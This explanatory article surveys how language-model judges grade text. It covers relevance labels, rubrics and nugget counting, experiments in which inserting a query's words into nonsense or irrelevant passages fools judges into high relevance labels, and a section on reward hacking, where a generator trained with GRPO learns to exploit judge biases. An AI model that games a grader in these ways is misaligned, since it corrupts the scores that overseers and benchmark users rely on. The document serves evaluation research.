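# Why language-model judges reward the mention of expected elements over the coherence of the whole text

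## How language models grade text

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that grades text according to written instructions. The practice spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, because human graders are slow and expensive and open-ended writing has no answer key. Judges now grade answers in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. They also label search results and provide scores for training other models. The model or system that produces the graded text is called the generator.

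Language-model judges often give credit because an expected word, fact or feature appears in a text, even when the text as a whole is wrong, bloated or incoherent. A benchmark with this fault can rank the wrong system first. Training on such scores can do more damage, because the generator learns to produce whatever scores well.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

To use an ordinary language model as a judge, someone writes a prompt, inserts the text to grade, and reads the grade from the model's reply. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide a scoring prompt into four parts: a task description, the question with the answer to grade, a description of what each score means and, optionally, a reference answer with a known score. Their template requires written feedback followed by a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The Substack writer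 cameronrwolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, recommends this order, arguing that explaining the score first makes it more accurate. Many prompts, however, forbid any explanation.

Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect how a language model grades text. Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the score descriptions without changing their content, then measured how closely each judge's ranking of responses to a set of chat questions matched GPT-4.1's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement fell only slightly for GPT-4o, from 0.69 to 0.67, but it fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

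Four forms of grading are common. The simplest is a relevance label, which comes from the evaluation of search engines. The judge receives a query and a passage and returns a number for how well the passage answers the query. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source reproduction of the judge that Microsoft developed for its search engine Bing. Bing uses such labels in production, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it seems related but does not answer the query, 2 if it has some answer, perhaps unclear or hidden among other material, and 3 only if it deals with the query throughout and contains the exact answer. The prompt includes steps for weighing the intent behind the search and the trustworthiness of the passage, but the judge outputs only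 the number.

The boundary between 1 and 2 on that scale separates text on the right topic from text that answers the question. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running forum for testing search systems. The evaluation used a scale from 0 to 4, based on how many parts of a long request a passage covers. Its prompt spells out the same distinction with the rule that "mere mentions or vague references do not qualify".

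A rubric divides quality into weighted criteria written for one particular prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives the question, the response and the whole list at once, and returns a short explanation and a true or false for each criterion. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if all the parts hold. Criteria can also describe faults, so a "true" for "Is overly verbose" counts against the response. A formula then combines the marks and weights into one score between 0 and 1. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, while other projects use language models to draft them.

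Nugget counting also starts from a list, in this case of short facts, called nuggets, that a good answer to a query should contain. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a tool called AutoNuggetizer that automates the work. A language model reads the query and a set of documents, drafts the nuggets, and labels each one "vital" if an answer needs it or "okay" if it is good to have but unnecessary. The model then decides whether a response supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all. The result measures recall, the share of the expected facts that appear in the response. A false sentence elsewhere in the response does not lower the score.

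Judges can also give an overall score without working through a list. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then return a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. A similar prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) allows only a digit from 0 to 9. These scores don't show how the judge weighs a gap in coverage against an error. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran judges without a rubric, but gave them more guidance. These judges scored five qualities from 1 to 7, briefly justifying each score, before giving an overall score that did not have to be the average. The prompt instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response.

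### Presence and coherence

Presence means that a text contains an expected element. Coherence means that the parts of a text fit together, do not contradict each other and serve the text's purpose. Good writing usually has both, so a grader can mistake one for the other.

A grader might expect an explanation of why ice floats on water to include four terms: density, hydrogen bonds, lattice and expansion. One answer reads: "Ice floats because of its density. As water freezes, hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice and cause expansion, which makes ice denser than liquid water, so it rises to the top." Another reads: "Freezing arranges water molecules in an open lattice. This expansion lowers the density, so ice floats." The second answer is correct, although it omits hydrogen bonds. The first includes all four terms but contradicts itself, because a substance becomes less dense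 when it expands, and a denser solid would sink.

On a checklist of the four terms, the wrong answer scores four out of four and the right answer scores three. All four items are presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. An absence-based criterion requires the response to be free of something, such as an error. Mahmoud and colleagues also put checks of truth in this group. If we add one absence-based criterion, "makes no false statement about density", and weight all five equally, both answers score four out of five. The right answer scores higher only if the absence of errors carries more weight than one missing term, or if the judge gives no credit for "density" in a sentence that gets density backwards.

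### Earlier automatic graders

Automatic grading had this weakness before language models. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) count the short runs of words that a text shares with a reference answer. Li and colleagues point out that these metrics measure similarity to that answer, not qualities such as factual accuracy.

Essay-scoring programs worked from features of the text. E-rater, from the testing company ETS, combines measures such as grammar errors, word length and word rarity, using weights that ETS derives from human scores. In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator, which turns a few keywords into grammatical gibberish. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman reports submitting 38 BABEL essays to e-rater. Sixteen received the top mark of 6, including one that began, "Theatre on proclamations will always be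 an experience of human life."

ETS's own test confirmed this. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ran 106,239 BABEL essays through e-rater, and most received a 4 or 5. A newer version with a discourse-coherence feature lowered many of the scores, but they were still far too high. The team then built a detector that separated BABEL essays from real ones without error on its test data. Perelman replied that no student could run BABEL in an exam, whereas students could still memorise long, rare words. The objection is fair, because the detector recognises only one generator's output and does not change why e-rater scores that output highly.

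Language-model judges now do much of the work that word-overlap metrics once did, but essay scoring has changed less. ETS still uses e-rater, and Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports that it gives AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters do, because polished language no longer implies sound reasoning. Some newer scorers use language models, and crude padding works badly on at least one of them. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested their employer's system on 545 short answers with a mean score of 3.11 out of 5. Pasting in a second copy of each answer lowered the mean to 2.82, and adding a restatement of the scenario left it almost unchanged. Adding a stock sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgmental, which sounded like what the test was looking for, raised the mean slightly, to 3.28.

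### From a score to a training reward

E-rater used word rarity as a measure of good vocabulary, and a judge's grade is used as a measure of good writing in the same way. A measurable substitute for the quality people want is called a proxy score. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the trouble with proxies to compression. Quality has many dimensions and a score has one, so very different texts, perhaps a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can receive the same score. This may do little harm while the texts are ordinary, but strong optimisation moves a generator towards unusual texts for which the score no longer matches the quality. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

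Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without improving, or while harming, the quality it stands for. The term suggests a scheming generator, but ordinary training can produce the result without any intent to cheat. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple model of how it happens:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

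Bias here means any systematic tendency in grading, such as favouring long answers or answers that include assurances of their own correctness. Random noise tends to cancel out over many grades but bias does not, so a generator can raise its scores by producing responses that the bias favours. The model is simplified because it treats bias as a property of the response alone, whereas credit for an expected term also depends on the question and on the items in the rubric.

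Researchers cannot measure true quality directly, so they check one judge against another. A reference judge is a stronger judge, or a panel of judges, that grades the same responses but has no part in the training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they call a stronger reference rather than ground truth. If scores from the judge used in training rise while the panel's do not, reward hacking is a likely explanation.

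Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, this score, called the reward, can come from a known answer or a set of software tests. Medical advice has no such check, so developers use the judge's score as the reward instead.

A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. "Policy" is the technical term for the generator. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of responses, 16 in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm then adjusts the generator to make responses that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. The further a score is from the average, the larger the adjustment. A penalty keeps the generator from drifting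 too far from the original model.

GRPO compares each response only with the others in its group, so a little undeserved credit can decide which one it reinforces. Suppose a generator writes four answers about floating ice, and a judge checks only for the four expected terms. Two answers score 0.75, including the correct one, which leaves out hydrogen bonds. A vague answer scores 0.5, and the self-contradictory answer scores 1. The average is 0.75, so GRPO reinforces the self-contradictory answer and neither reinforces nor discourages the correct one. One such update changes very little, but the medical training set of Mahmoud and colleagues held 12,519 prompts, and each run went through it five times, which comes to about a million graded responses.

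## When the words of a query are taken for an answer to it

When a judge labels relevance, the expected elements are just the words of the query, whereas a rubric or a list of nuggets contains whole facts. A simple test of whether the judge rewards mere mention is to add those words to a text that does not answer the query and see whether the label rises. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues ran this test on nine models in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024). All nine gave some undeserved credit, even though the best of them agreed with human assessors about as well as assessors agree with one another.

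### How the test worked

The team first tested the models on ordinary labelling, using 129 queries and 4,222 passages from two earlier TREC evaluations. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already labelled every passage. The models used the assessors' 0-to-3 scale, which UMBRELA also uses. A passage that merely seems related to the query gets a 1, and only one with the exact answer gets a 3.

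The nine models were Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, Command-R and Command-R+ from Cohere, Llama 3 8B and 70B from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Each was tested with three prompts. The basic prompt gives the scale and allows only a number in reply. The rationale prompt requires an explanation before the label. The utility prompt instructs the judge to imagine writing a report on the subject, then to score how well the passage matches the searcher's intent and how trustworthy it is before giving the final label, without writing out its reasoning.

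Alaofi and colleagues then read cases where the larger models disagreed with the NIST assessors. The most common error was a false positive, a passage that the model labelled relevant and the assessor did not. Many of these passages contained the words of the query but nothing useful. For the query "business architect role definition", GPT-4 accepted a passage that includes the question of what a business architect does, repeats the phrase "Business Architect Role Definition" and then covers career paths and certifications without ever defining the role.

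Consistent with this impression, passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for passages it rightly rejected. The other eight models showed a similar gap. This correlation proves little, because a passage with more of the query's words may also come closer to answering it in other ways. So the team added the query's words to two kinds of passage.

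The first kind was nonsense, made of 100 words drawn at random from a standard collection of American English, with one passage for each of the 53 queries from 2021. The second kind was readable text. For every combination of model and prompt, the team picked 50 real search results that both the NIST assessor and the model had labelled non-relevant. It then inserted either the whole query at a random point or each word of the query separately at random points.

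One of the readable passages explains the surname Welsh. The query, "where does the welsh language originate from", was inserted into the middle of it. GPT-4 had given the passage a 0 before the insertion, and 0 is still the right label because a question adds no information about its own answer. A 1 might be defensible, since the altered passage does now "seem related" to the query, but nothing in the scale supports a 3.

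### What the models did

Under the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of the nonsense passages containing the whole query (roughly 14 of 53) a 3, the label for "perfectly relevant". The sample is small, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but a sound judge would not have given any of them a 3. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave any label above 0.

| Prompt | Random words, whole query | Random words, scattered query words | Readable passage, whole query | Readable passage, scattered query words |
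|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30% | 26% | 32% | 46% |
| Rationale | 17% | 6% | 24% | 20% |
| Utility | 11% | 8% | 40% | 40% |

Requiring an explanation helped GPT-4 in every column. The utility prompt helped with nonsense, but on readable passages it did worse than the basic prompt in one column and slightly better in the other.

GPT-4 mislabeled readable passages more often than nonsense, but its errors were smaller. On the readable passages, most of its wrong labels were 1s, and only a few were 2s or 3s. Alaofi and colleagues expected these passages to be harder, since a search system had returned each of them for the same query. TREC counts both 0 and 1 as non-relevant when it reduces the scale to yes or no, so most of these errors would disappear from an evaluation of that kind. They would remain in any evaluation or training reward that uses the full scale.

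Because the right label is always 0, a model's average error in this test is its average label. GPT-4o averaged 0.00 on nonsense with either insertion, and 0.16 and 0.12 on readable passages. Command-R did worst, averaging 1.39 on readable passages containing the whole query. Every model did worse on readable passages than on nonsense, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4 with the whole query (0.38 against 0.37).

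Larger models were not always safer. On nonsense containing the whole query, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.69 and the smaller Llama 3 model 0.27, while GPT-4 averaged 0.37 and the older, cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo 0.09.

### Why agreement with humans hid the fault

Researchers usually validate a relevance judge by comparing its labels with human ones, often using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By this measure, GPT-4o matched the best human-to-human agreement that Alaofi and colleagues found in earlier studies, and GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Command-R+ were also competitive with human assessors.

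Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, kappa had a correlation of −0.678 with the average error in the keyword tests, so judges that agreed more with humans tended to be harder to fool. But this correlation accounts for less than half of the variation. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 agreed with the assessors about equally well, yet Llama's average error on nonsense containing the whole query was almost twice as large. The basic prompt showed good agreement with the assessors but was substantially more vulnerable in the keyword tests.

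One reason is that agreement is an average over ordinary search results, which rarely look like random words with a question in the middle, so a judge can handle such text terribly without lowering its kappa. Another is that a single agreement figure combines two kinds of error. Under the basic prompt, the NIST assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's non-relevant labels but only 56% of its relevant ones. Someone who uses the judge to find good passages depends entirely on the second figure.

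Averages also don't show where the errors occur. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) grouped similar query-passage pairs and found that disagreements between models and humans were concentrated in certain groups. Models were less reliable on queries that were ambiguous, concerned policy or sought a definition, as the one about business architects did. Some of the wrong labels in these groups were too strict, and others were too generous.

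Some validations check only whether human and model labels rank the competing search systems in the same order, not whether individual labels agree. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on conversational systems in which the two rankings matched perfectly, although agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. Errors on single passages can cancel out when a ranking averages over thousands of them. A fault that raises every system's score does not cancel out, but it may leave the ranking unchanged and so go undetected.

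### Possible explanations

Matching words is usually a sensible shortcut. Web passages that contain a query's words are far more likely to answer it than passages that do not, and search engines relied on this for decades. A language model could easily have learned the same association from its training text.

Judging relevance by query words fails on search results, because the search system has already used those words to select the passages. A rough calculation from Alaofi and colleagues' figures, combining GPT-4's error rates with the share of query words found in each type of error, implies that passages contained about 73% of the query's words whether assessors called them relevant or non-relevant. Within this pool, the share of query words was therefore almost no help in predicting relevance, but GPT-4's labels still followed it.

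A second possibility is that judges simply lean towards calling passages relevant. The NIST assessors called 33% of the passages relevant, while under the basic prompt GPT-4 called 53% relevant and Command-R+ 84%. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found a similar lean in four small open models. On the 0-to-3 scale, 45% to 67% of the models' labels were higher than the human label, and only 5% to 12% were lower.

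Generous use of the scale does not fully explain this. Yu and colleagues also had the judges pick the better of two passages, showing them each pair in both orders. When one passage had the top human grade and the other was non-relevant, the judges' two choices contradicted each other in nearly a third of cases. Across all the pairs, when a judge chose the same passage both times, it was right at least 85% of the time. So when the judges erred, it was usually because they could not tell the passages apart, not because they firmly preferred the worse one.

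A general lean toward calling passages relevant cannot explain the insertion results by itself, though, because the models had scored the readable passages 0 before the query was inserted. It may lower the threshold for relevance, so that a small effect from matching words is enough. Not all judges have this lean, since GPT-4o called 32% of passages relevant under the basic prompt, almost exactly the human rate.

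Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, offer evidence against the keyword explanation. They tested three models on Wikipedia articles, using prompts that described what the searcher wanted in more detail than a bare query. Llama-3.1-8B accepted about 70% of the non-relevant articles that search systems had ranked highest. Its relevance scores for those articles rose only weakly with word overlap, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two collections (1 would be perfect). GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini made the opposite error, rejecting between 28% and 43% of the articles that human assessors had found relevant.

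These results show that a judge can be far too lenient, or too strict, for reasons other than matching words. They are weaker evidence on whether matching words affect its judgments. All the non-relevant articles in the correlation test ranked in the top 100 for their query, so most probably shared many words with it. A correlation is bound to be low when the articles differ little in overlap. Inserting the query's words into a fixed text avoids this problem.

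Human assessors sometimes take the same shortcut. In *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments*, Kinney, Huffman and Zhai (2008) compared experts with generalists on specialist queries, such as programming and biomedical ones. The generalists often seemed to give up on understanding the query and rely on surface features such as matching keywords. Knowing the purpose of a search also helps assessors judge the results. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid assessors to choose between a better and a worse set of results. Those who had issued the query themselves chose the better set more reliably than those who had not. A language-model judge that sees only the query is in the same position as the assessors who had not issued it.

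The comparison with people is limited. *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement* (2018), an eye-tracking experiment, found that features unrelated to the query were better predictors of where assessors looked than query-related features were. Alaofi and colleagues gave their altered passages only to models, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4's 26%, though a careful person seems unlikely to rate a hundred random words as a perfect answer.

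### Tests on newer models

The models in the 2024 test are now old. The most informative newer test is by Yu and colleagues, because it separates the meaning of an answer from the words of the question. They took passages that both the human assessors and the judge had called non-relevant, and added one sentence to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", they wrote in one version that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives, which answers the query without using its words. In a second version, they wrote that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping. In a third, they just repeated the query.

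The four judges were Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B, all using versions of the UMBRELA prompt. When given a real answer phrased in different words, most of them chose a label of 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues read this as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words. That seems too harsh a reading of the 2s, since the scale reserves that label for an answer hidden among other material, and the test passages had one good sentence in front of unrelated text.

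Errors on the other two versions are harder to excuse. Gemma labeled the empty sentence about word grouping similarly to a real answer. It rated passages that contained the whole query but no answer even higher, calling most of them perfectly relevant. Qwen mostly kept the word-grouping passages at 0, and both Qwen and Mistral handled the repeated query fairly well.

Length does not explain the difference. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues found that padding a poor passage tends to raise its label, but the repeated query was much shorter than the sentence about word grouping and had the larger effect.

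Other recent results also vary by model. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B gave a 2 or 3 to fewer than 3% of unrelated passages containing the query or its keywords, not counting labels of 1. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, July 2026) still found that adding the query phrase to passages raised false positives from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B.

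None of these tests included a leading model of 2026. GPT-4o's results suggest that added query words may now have little effect on the strongest judges, but Llama 3 70B did poorly, which is a reason to test each model instead of relying on its size. Weaker judges still matter because labelling is done in bulk, so price affects the choice of model. With the basic prompt, labelling the passages in the 2024 test cost $29.49 with GPT-4 and $2.63 with Llama 3 70B.

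## How a judge marks a checklist item as met

A rubric gives a judge something more definite to look for than the words of a query, because each criterion states what the response should contain. The judge still has to decide whether the text it finds is close enough to the criterion. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to take iron tablets, and the reply includes: "Take the tablet with a glass of orange juice, and don't drink tea with it. It may cause constipation." One criterion in the rubric is "Explains that vitamin C helps the body absorb iron."

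The judge might explain that the reply recommends orange juice, which helps absorption because it contains vitamin C, and then mark the item as met. That explanation is true, but the judge supplied the fact about vitamin C. The reply never gives a reason for the orange juice, so a patient who runs out might use milk instead, which makes absorption worse.

This is an example of over-crediting, which means marking a criterion as met when a reference judge marks it as unmet.

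### Comparing a judge with a stronger panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI collected tens of thousands of such cases for their May 2026 study. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate and more expensive judge, in the other. The science set had 19,806 training prompts, about 1.5 times as many as the medical set. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models wrote with the help of reference answers.

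Every 25 training steps, the generator answered 300 test prompts on its subject. The training judge and the reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses with the same rubrics and grading prompt. The team counted a case of over-crediting only if the training judge had newly accepted a criterion since the previous check and all three panel members rejected it. The four runs produced 53,447 such cases, even though requiring a unanimous panel leaves out many doubtful ones.

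The prompt requires every part of a criterion to hold, except in lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. It has no rule for facts that a response only implies or for cases of doubt. By contrast, the German prompt for grading students' answers in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) forbids the judge to add implied statements and requires "false" whenever a yes-or-no item is in doubt.

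To find out why the training judge had failed, the team gave GPT-5.4 each criterion with the explanations from the training judge and the panel. GPT-5.4 described each failure in one sentence that left out the subject matter. The team grouped these sentences into types of failure, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned each case to a type.

### Three kinds of over-crediting

In 36.0% of the cases, the judge marked a compound criterion as met when the response met only part of it. For example, a rubric for the question about iron tablets might include "States that iron tablets can cause constipation and black stools," and the judge marks it as met when the response mentions only constipation. In 32.9% of all cases, the response missed one of two or more required conditions, as in this example. The other 3% or so involved lists, such as when a criterion required three side effects and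 the response gave two. Giving credit for partly met criteria was the most common error, even though the grading prompt explicitly rules it out.

In another 34.6% of the cases, the judge treated unstated content as stated. In about half of these, the required claim was missing and the judge inferred it, as with vitamin C and the orange juice. In the rest, the reply made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. For example, the criterion might be "Advises against drinking tea with the tablet because tea reduces absorption", and the reply gives the advice but not the reason. A strict reader could equally call this a compound criterion with one part missing, so the exact split between the two categories depends on how GPT-5.4-nano sorted the borderline cases.

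In the remaining 29.4% of cases, the judge matched the response to the criterion too loosely. Usually the response was only on the right topic (21.1% of all cases). For example, a criterion might read "States that treatment should continue for about three months after haemoglobin returns to normal", and the reply might say "Iron tablets take time to work, so keep taking them as your doctor advises." Both concern how long to take the tablets, but the reply gives no length of time. Less often, the judge accepted a related concept instead of the required one. It might accept advice to get a haemoglobin test when the criterion requires a ferritin test, which measures the body's stores of iron.

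Giving credit for being on topic most closely resembles the errors in relevance labelling, where passages scored well for containing the words of the query. Accepting half of a compound criterion is similar, because the judge treats one expected element as if it were all of them. Crediting inferred content is different, because the response never mentions what the judge gives credit for. In all three cases, something in the response makes the required content seem likely to be there.

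The mix of errors was nearly the same for both training judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B. The mix also stayed nearly the same throughout training, even as the weaker judge over-credited more. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in checking rubrics rather than blind spots of one model.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Both training judges come from OpenAI, and so do the models that described and sorted the errors. Both judges used the same rubrics, and if those rubrics contain many compound criteria, any judge that makes mistakes will make many of them on compound criteria. The overall percentages mostly reflect GPT-4o-mini, which produced roughly seven in every eight cases. Because the instructions to GPT-5.4 assumed that the training judge was wrong, the sorting could not reveal cases where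 the panel was wrong.

### How often judges get a criterion wrong

Before training, the team compared possible judges against the panel's majority vote on the small generator's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. A false positive is a criterion that the judge marks as met but the panel does not, and a false negative is the reverse.

| Judge | Medical, false positives | Medical, false negatives | Science, false positives | Science, false negatives |
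|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |

The small generator failed most of the criteria, so each judge had many more chances to wrongly accept an item than to wrongly reject one. Every judge in the table made more false positives than false negatives, but these percentages are shares of all verdicts, so the difference may not reflect a general lean towards "met".

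*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of a response's failed criteria that the judge marks as passed. This share can be roughly estimated for the medical prompts. On a separate set of these prompts, the panel's verdicts gave the untrained generator about 29% of the available rubric weight. If the generator met about 30% of the criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted over half of the unmet criteria and rejected only about 3% of the met ones. The corresponding figures are about 15% and 23% for GPT-4o-mini, and about 7% and 11% for GPT-OSS-120B.

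By this estimate, Qwen3-30B-A3B leaned heavily towards "met" on medical prompts, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were, if anything, too strict. The estimate is crude, but those two judges still lean towards strictness as long as the generator met fewer than 40% of the criteria. Under the same assumption, GPT-4o-mini did lean towards "met" on science prompts, accepting about 28% of unmet criteria and rejecting 15% of met ones. The raw counts still matter for training because they show how much of the reward is undeserved.

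### Whether the panel is right

All these figures treat the panel as correct, but some of its members are stricter than others. When the team compared each member with the other two, most of GPT-5.4's disagreements were rejections, while most of Gemini 3 Pro's were acceptances.

The team also compared the judges with medical and science experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies passes and how well it identifies fails, with 100 as a perfect score. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both subjects, level with the panel, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. So when GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, there is no strong reason to assume that the panel is right. There is more reason to trust the panel over GPT-4o-mini, though the gap is only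 a few points.

Human marks are also an inconsistent standard. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of physicians independently marked 911 criteria. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

One way to avoid this problem is to build answers for which the right verdict is known in advance. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with a checklist of ten facts. Every answer contained a random selection of the ten. Zhu replaced about two-thirds of the omitted facts with a sentence on the same subject that did not state the fact.

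Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4% of the absent facts as present and only 0.1% of the present facts as absent. One answer, about how a refrigerator works, includes the sentence "Expansion causes the refrigerant to cool to a temperature below the interior." Haiku correctly marked that fact as present, but it also gave credit for "The liquid refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, dropping its pressure." The answer never mentions a valve or a drop in pressure. Anyone who knows how refrigerators work could infer both from the word "expansion", so the error is easy to miss. Haiku did reject a different fact where the answer had the direction of heat flow backwards, so it was not accepting everything on the subject.

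Five of the 130 checklist items that Zhu could score accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, which suggests that an item's wording matters a great deal.

Zhu's design gives stronger evidence of a bias towards "met" than the comparison with the panel, because the correct verdict does not depend on another judge. However, the answers repeat the checklist facts word for word, so a judge has almost no reason to miss one that is present. Ordinary writing can express the same fact in many ways, so false negatives would probably be more common there. The experiment also tested only one judge, which failed to return usable verdicts for 30 of the 210 answers.

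### What the lean towards "met" depends on

Compared with human markers, newer judges do not all err in the same direction. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive models on students' chemistry answers marked by teaching assistants and on chatbot replies from HealthBench marked by physicians. The table gives the share of unmet criteria that each judge accepted and the share of met criteria that it rejected.

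| Judge | Chemistry, unmet but accepted | Chemistry, met but rejected | HealthBench, unmet but accepted | HealthBench, met but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 17% | 17% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21% | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30% | 14% | 24% | 23% |

GPT-5.6 Luna was lenient with the chemistry students and harsh with the chatbots. Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly harsh on chemistry and about balanced on HealthBench. The judge, the subject and the criteria all seem to affect the direction of the errors. A universal tendency to mark items as met cannot explain these differences.

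A judge's verdicts also depend on how "met" is defined. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. Without a definition, Jev accepted 61% of the unmet chemistry criteria. Adding an instruction that defined "met" and "unmet" cut this to 35%, and Jev rejected about 10% of the met criteria either way. But the instruction described "met" in terms of something "present in the submission", and it lowered Jev's accuracy by 31 percentage points on a HealthBench criterion that requires a response to be free of harmful inaccuracies. That result rests on 13 cases at most, but it shows how a definition that suits criteria requiring something to be present can fail on one requiring something to be absent.

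The content of the checklist sometimes matters more than the choice of judge. In one experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), at least 96% of correct reports passed under a hand-written checklist, whichever model did the judging, but no more than 4% passed under a checklist generated by a language model. Nearly every generated item that failed a correct report required content that the report was not supposed to include, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A judge can therefore look very strict with one checklist and very lenient with another, even when it reads the reports in the same way.

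Vague criteria add to the problem. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, found that judges agreed with one another far more on criteria written for a particular question than on generic ones. Most of the judges in *RubricEval* (2026) did badly on criteria about topic scope, general quality and task completion, which have no clear-cut test. For a criterion like "discusses treatment options", there may be no correct answer to how much discussion is enough.

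There is only weak evidence that judges over-credit because they mark the whole rubric at once, which could let a good impression from one item spill over to the next. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges mark medical criteria one at a time, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

Some judges mark items as "met" too readily on some material, and the problem is severe for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The cause is still uncertain. It may be careless reading, generous inference, or a reasonable disagreement about what the criterion requires.

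### When naming the element is part of the quality

In the iron-tablet example, the wording of the explanation does not matter as long as the patient learns what vitamin C does. Wording can matter more in legal writing, because a conclusion needs an authority behind it and the reader uses the statute's name to find that authority. An answer that makes the right argument without naming the statute can therefore lack something a lawyer needs.

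In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models score the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination, each out of 10. Every grader had the question, an official model answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation.

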